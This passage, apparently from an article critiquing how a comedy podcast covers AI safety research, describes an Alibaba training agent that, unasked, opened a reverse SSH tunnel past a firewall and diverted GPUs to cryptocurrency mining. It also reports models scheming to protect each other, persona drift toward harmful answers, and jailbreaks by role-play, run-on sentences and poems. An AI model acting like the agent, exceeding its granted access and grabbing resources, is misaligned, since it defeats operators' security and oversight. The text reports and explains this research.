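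The researchers used three models that anyone can download, made by Google, Alibaba and Meta, and had each one play 275 characters. As a model answers, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for each character, which gave each character a position on a map, and then looked for the direction in which the positions differed most. In all three models, this direction, which they called the Assistant Axis, ran from roles close to the normal assistant, such as consultant and analyst, to roles such as ghost and hermit.

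They then tested whether the axis affected behaviour. Pushing a model's activations towards the assistant end made it harder to talk the model into another role. Pushing them the other way made the model more likely to claim to be somebody else, and at the extreme it wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

The models also drifted without being pushed. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code but moved away when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Models that had drifted far were more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers' remedy, activation capping, pulls the numbers back only when they leave the normal range. It cut harmful answers by roughly half in tests where users tried to get around the safeguards by assigning the model a character, and the models lost little of their ability.

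According to the show notes, Stockley learned that "one wrong turn leads straight to demon mode". A model can leave its assistant role and become dangerous, as this suggests, but the drift in ordinary conversations was usually gradual, and most of the characters far from the assistant are strange but not harmful.

The phrase also leaves out the most useful finding, which is the kind of conversation that causes drift. That finding was relevant to the other half of the episode, where Ruiz described how AI companies make money from loneliness. The notes linked to a report that Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, had settled a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A lonely user who confides in a chatbot for hours is having the kind of conversation in which the researchers saw models drift. The notes are only a short advertisement for the discussion, so the hosts may have made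 this connection on air.

### The Alibaba agent

In episode 93, in March 2026, Stockley told the story of an Alibaba AI that had begun mining cryptocurrency. Mining means running calculations for a digital currency's network in return for new coins, and it takes a lot of computing power. The story comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Alibaba researchers on how they built ROME, an agent for programming and similar tasks. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. To do the tasks, the agent had to run commands on Alibaba's servers.

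Early one morning, the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept recurring across different training runs, and the researchers compared their times with the agent's records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was running its own code.

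In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network to an outside computer, which can give that computer a way past the firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining, and nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers described the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools by rewarding its results.

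The Audible entry for The AI Fix episode *Fruit fly brain uploads and the AI that went rogue* calls this "a cryptomining side hustle". The mining was real and unrequested, but "side hustle" implies a wish to earn money, and Alibaba's account doesn't show that the agent had one. The agent may have come across mining by chance while trying out commands, since instructions for it are common in the text and code that models learn from. Or it may have been gathering resources because they are useful for almost any goal, a possibility that worries safety researchers much more. Alibaba's account, a short passage in a long report, doesn't give outsiders enough detail to decide between the two.

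An ordinary firewall caught the agent before the people training it noticed anything. The joke also hides this detail, which is the most important one for a security team. Stockley's ransomware forecasts describe criminals directing agents, but this agent caused a security incident with no attacker involved.

### What the jokes cost

Comedy let Stockley present research to people who would never read a paper about activations. Some of the jokes left the explanation accurate and easy to follow. In Cluley's *How Hackers Turned AI into Their New Henchmen*, an episode of Smashing Security with Stockley as guest, Cluley explained a trick that gets past a chatbot's safeguards with a sentence that never stops. He demonstrated by going on and on, until Stockley interrupted to say he had worked with programmers "who use exactly the same tactic".

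Other jokes changed the finding. Episode 88 covered a paper about a trade-off between making language models safe and stopping them from inventing facts. In the show notes, this became the discovery that truth and safety "might be mutually exclusive". That is a much stronger claim, because in a trade-off, increasing one tends to reduce the other, but a developer can still have a good deal of both.

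The title of episode 98 included the claim that ChatGPT "is making you dumber". Nik Roberts, the guest host, discussed an MIT study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, some with ChatGPT's help. The researchers had asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb" to describe their results, which came from a small group doing one kind of task.

A week earlier, the notes had described Claude Mythos as so dangerous that Anthropic "can't let anyone use it". The story's link led to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Two episodes later, the show covered reports that American spies were also using the model.

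News sites exaggerate in the same way, but they can't justify it as comedy. Episode 96's claim that Gemini "lies to save its friend" followed a headline about AI models that "secretly scheme" to protect each other. The AI Fix at least linked to its sources, and sometimes to their critics. For Stockley's story about poems that defeat safeguards, the show notes listed both the paper and an article dismissing it as "chatbot-made marketing 'science'".

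The show could also be more sceptical than Stockley's employer. The notes to episode 78 said that Anthropic "fails to provide much in the way of evidence" for the suspected Chinese spying campaign it had just disclosed, and they linked to an article on how much human work the campaign had still required. ThreatDown relied on the case more readily in its 2026 *State of Malware*.
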